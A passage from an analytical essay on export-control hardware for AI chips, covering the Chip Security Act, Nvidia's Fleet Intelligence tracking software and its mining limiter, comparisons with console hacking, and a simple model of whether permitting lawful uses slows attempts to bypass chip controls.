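The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to requiring any of this. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports differed on what it required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a press release from another House committee, described location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the approved version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, accepted companies' existing security practices, and let the government waive some of the rules.

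By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the final version. The bill would oblige the government to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

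Nvidia opposed built-in controls in 2025, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that an attacker who found a kill switch could shut down a system that depended on the chip. It compared the controls to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access to users' messages and turned out to have serious flaws. But Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls.

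That December Nvidia announced such software under the heading "Opt-In", and in May 2026 released it as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it on their servers, where it reads data from the chips and, according to Nvidia, doesn't change how they work. But in early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to join if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory for all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia named no penalties for refusing it.

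Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that he denied that the company had deliberately diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

So far, the software on sale and the bill closest to becoming law are meant to locate chips. Neither stops a lawful owner from running a program, so chip owners have much less to resent than PlayStation 3 owners did when they lost Linux. Licensing and limits on cluster size could change that.

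### Consoles as a precedent

The people who design these controls have mostly looked beyond consoles for precedents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that much of the necessary technology is already in wide use, citing the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, and a security chip that many multiplayer games use to prevent cheating. Petrie and Aarne's bibliography has 84 entries, none of them about consoles. They drew on Volkswagen, whose engineers rigged cars to pass emissions tests, and on the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that controls need not be perfect if most actors would lose more than they gained by breaking the rules. Microsoft set a similar goal for the Xbox One when it tried to make a hack cost more than ten games.

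Security specialist Chris Rohlf (2024) compared controls on AI chips to the technology that stops people copying films and games. He was pessimistic about the chip controls because an adversary trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone.

Politicians have mentioned consoles mainly to say that AI chips are different. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said his export bill "is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). After questioning Nvidia's top lawyer in December, he complained that the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

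These comparisons cover how strong the protection is and how much an attacker would spend, but not Steil's question of whether some attackers would stop if they got what they wanted.

### Who would attack a governed chip

Whether permitted uses would reduce bypass attempts depends on who the attackers are. The table compares the likely attackers with console hobbyists. The comparison is a judgement, based partly on Petrie and Aarne's analysis of threats.

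| Group | What they want | Money and skill | Access to chips | Would they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console hobbyists | Linux, homebrew or a challenge | Little money, sometimes great skill | Own a console | Usually |
| Smugglers | Profit from resale | Plenty of money; can hire skill | Buy through intermediaries | No |
| States | Military or economic advantage | Hundreds or thousands of specialists | Can obtain many | No |
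| Barred firms | Computing power for AI | Large budgets and good engineers | Smuggled or rented | Probably not |
| Lawful owners whose work is blocked | To use what they paid for | From a university laboratory to a large company | Own or rent them | Some would |
| Researchers | Discovery, reputation or a challenge | Modest money, great skill | Limited by price | Usually |

AI chip smuggling involves far more money than modchips did. The largest modchip maker for the first Xbox earned perhaps $1 million from its chips. According to Exame, American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that a single intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. No court had ruled on these accusations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, supporters of another bill cited reports of at least eight Chinese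 smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

Smugglers, however, have not needed to hack anything. The prosecutors described them using false routes and deceiving inspectors. Smugglers would have a reason to pay for a technical bypass only if location checks became effective, much as pirates attacked the PS3's system software because they had no easier method.

States can assign far more people to bypassing chip controls than the four hackers who presented the break of the PS3's signing keys. Petrie and Aarne thought that a state secretly evading a treaty might use hundreds of people, and one openly abandoning a treaty might use thousands of technical experts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that secretly evading the controls could bring large economic or military advantages, so AI developers and governments may try very hard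 to do so.

A better rule would satisfy some lawful chip owners but not others. It would remove the grievance of a university whose chips stop working because of a licensing error, but it would still forbid what an AI company wants if the company wants to train a larger model than the law allows. Petrie and Aarne expected such a company to act secretly, with only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. The "Stop Stealing our Chips Act", which the Senate passed in May 2026, would increase that fear by paying people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Console makers had no comparable deterrent against hobbyists, who worked in the open and were often proud of it.

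Researchers who enjoy the challenge most resemble the people who broke the consoles. Permission to run programs would not satisfy them, as Hotz and Gaasedelen showed, and they already have it on AI chips, but they might accept permission to attack the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite the results of a public contest in which Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, invited people to break the security of its RP2350 chip. Such a contest gives researchers a hard target and some recognition, and the maker learns of flaws before it relies on the chip for anything important. It would probably satisfy these researchers more than any exemption for lawful users would.

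### The model applied to chips

In the earlier model, permission delays a break only if it reduces the attackers' total effort by a larger percentage than the foothold reduces the work needed to break the chip. Suppose that lawful owners whose uses are blocked supply 5 per cent of the effort against a governed chip, and that permitting those uses removes 90 per cent of the owners' effort. Total effort then falls by 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, so permission delays a break only if the foothold saves the remaining attackers less than 4.5 per cent of the work.

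Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the arithmetic shows how little is at stake under these assumptions. If a chip without the permission would last 36 months:

| Work that the foothold saves | Time until a bypass |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7 months |
| 2% | 36.9 months |
| 4.5% | 36.0 months |
| 20%, as in the console example | 30.2 months |

At best the designers gain less than two months, and they could lose almost six.

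Permitting one more lawful use of AI chips might help attackers only a little, because owners can already run their own code on them, which is what OtherOS let attackers do on the PlayStation 3. The greater danger is that firms could abuse the exemption. If a regulator exempts medical research, for example, a barred firm may claim to be doing it, and someone would have to check.

The model also assumes that all attackers share their results, which is much less likely with AI chips than with consoles. States and smugglers keep their discoveries secret, but they can read what others publish. Suppose the hostile 95 per cent consists of five equal groups that hide their work from one another, while lawful owners publish everything. Each hostile group can then draw on 24 units of effort, 19 of its own and 5 from the lawful owners. Satisfying the lawful owners cuts this to 19.5, a fall of nearly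 19 per cent. Permission then helps as long as the foothold saves less than that, and with no foothold at all the chip would last about 44 months instead of 36. A small group that publishes could therefore matter much more than its share of the effort suggests. If one state supplies most of the hostile effort, though, the fall moves back towards 4.5 per cent.

A first bypass may also be harder to reuse on AI chips than on consoles, where one published exploit can serve every owner. Rohlf thought designers should try to make each governed chip separately hard to defeat, so that an attacker who had opened one would have to repeat much of the work for the next. Petrie and Aarne noted that stealing a valuable AI model might require compromising only one device, but that escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. If designers achieve what Rohlf proposed, a hobbyist's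 success with one chip would help smugglers much less than fail0verflow's work helped pirates.

### Why lawful owners still matter

The case for applying Steil's lesson therefore depends largely on the risk that hostile buyers will use published work. A hostile buyer can't easily recruit a gifted academic or a frustrated engineer at a cloud company, but can read what they publish for free. A laboratory that published a way around a faulty licence check could help a smuggling network just as fail0verflow's exploits helped pirates, but with far worse consequences.

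Narrow controls give fewer people a reason to bypass them, since an owner who hardly notices a control is unlikely to spend months defeating it. Petrie and Aarne's design goals favour such controls, though they justify them as a way to limit the burden on AI developers, not to reduce the number of attackers. They want false alarms to be rare, compliance to be simple, and normal development work to continue almost unchanged. They also suggest that FlexHEGs should add only 1 or 2 per cent to costs in typical cases.

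Preserving trust in updates is another, perhaps better, reason for restraint. Sony damaged that trust with firmware 3.21. The designers of governed chips will need owners to install updates, both to fix flaws and, with FlexHEGs, to change the rules as AI develops. If owners expect each update to take something away, cautious owners will delay installing it, and known flaws will stay unpatched for longer. An expiring licence could force them to update, but owners who object could then no longer stay on the old firmware. They would have to accept the update, buy another company's chips or attack the control.

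Fleet Intelligence is a mild example of how terms can change, since it went from optional to compulsory for many foreign customers within a year. The change removed no functions, and Nvidia had good reason to make it because of the smuggling. But customers who remember the first announcement may doubt the next promise that a control will stay voluntary. Designers could limit this problem by specifying before a sale which functions updates may never remove. FlexHEGs could in principle enforce such a promise, since they would accept only updates approved by agreed parties, who could include the owner.

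### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict a use of its graphics chips that was legal in most countries. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by running calculations, and gamers struggled to find any in shops. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. It later added limiters to new versions of other cards.

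Nvidia avoided Sony's worst mistake because it did not limit the cards it had already sold. It also offered miners a separate line of processors without the limiter, which resembles Steil's advice to give each group what it wants. Neither measure kept attackers away. Developers of mining software recovered more and more of the lost speed, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a mining marketplace, released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Three months earlier, a group called Lapsus$ had stolen data from Nvidia's network and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The demand is poor evidence of why they attacked, since extortionists have reason to adopt a popular cause, but it does show that they expected support from owners.

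The limiter is the best evidence that blocking a lawful use can attract skilled attacks on a chip similar to AI chips. It also suggests that, for some controls, lawful owners may supply more than 5 per cent of the effort. The people who defeated the limiter were running businesses or hoping to, and a limit on how many AI chips can work together would also block uses that earn money. If lawful owners supplied 25 per cent of the effort and permission removed nine-tenths of their share, total effort would fall by 22.5 per cent. Permission would then help as long as the foothold it gave the remaining attackers saved them less than 22.5 per cent of the work.

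But the separate mining processors didn't satisfy miners. They had no video output, so miners couldn't sell them to gamers afterwards, and gaming cards were still profitable to mine with. Nvidia could have removed the motive to bypass its limiter only by allowing unrestricted mining on gaming cards, which it had built the limiter to prevent. The motive disappeared without any concession from Nvidia in September 2022, when Ethereum changed its design and stopped paying for mining.

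### What permission cannot offer

Controls on AI chips have the same difficulty with the attackers who matter most. Sony could permit Linux without giving up its income from games. But a firm barred from buying the chips wants large amounts of advanced computing power, and a government that permitted this would be abandoning its policy. Exempting universities or small companies would not change what that firm wants or what a smuggler can earn by supplying it.

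These attackers can also get round the controls without defeating a chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists stockpiles of ungoverned chips and the secret manufacture of new ones among the threats, and argues for active oversight to detect evasion as well as better protection against tampering. Renting chips is simpler still. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it, so a Chinese company could use chips in another country without importing any. American rules against this came into force on 19 November 2026.

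The consoles give only modest support for relying on permission, since even the Xbox One's resistance to attack probably came more from its hardware than from Developer Mode. Makers of governed chips would face richer and more patient attackers than Microsoft did. If they have to choose between spending money on stronger hardware and on pleasing lawful owners, the hardware should usually come first. Often they won't have to choose, since a narrow rule may cost no more than a broad one.

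Letting the barred buyers themselves buy chips legally would be the permission most likely to affect hostile demand, and the United States has tried a limited version. In the winter of 2025–26 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the newest then on sale. Supporters of such sales could argue, as Steil did about Linux, that a buyer with a legal supply has less reason to break the rules. Mast advised against the sales on military grounds. Eastland reported that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China. The large smuggling scheme that prosecutors described took place in 2024 and 2025, before the policy could have had much effect, so it can't show whether legal sales reduce smuggling.
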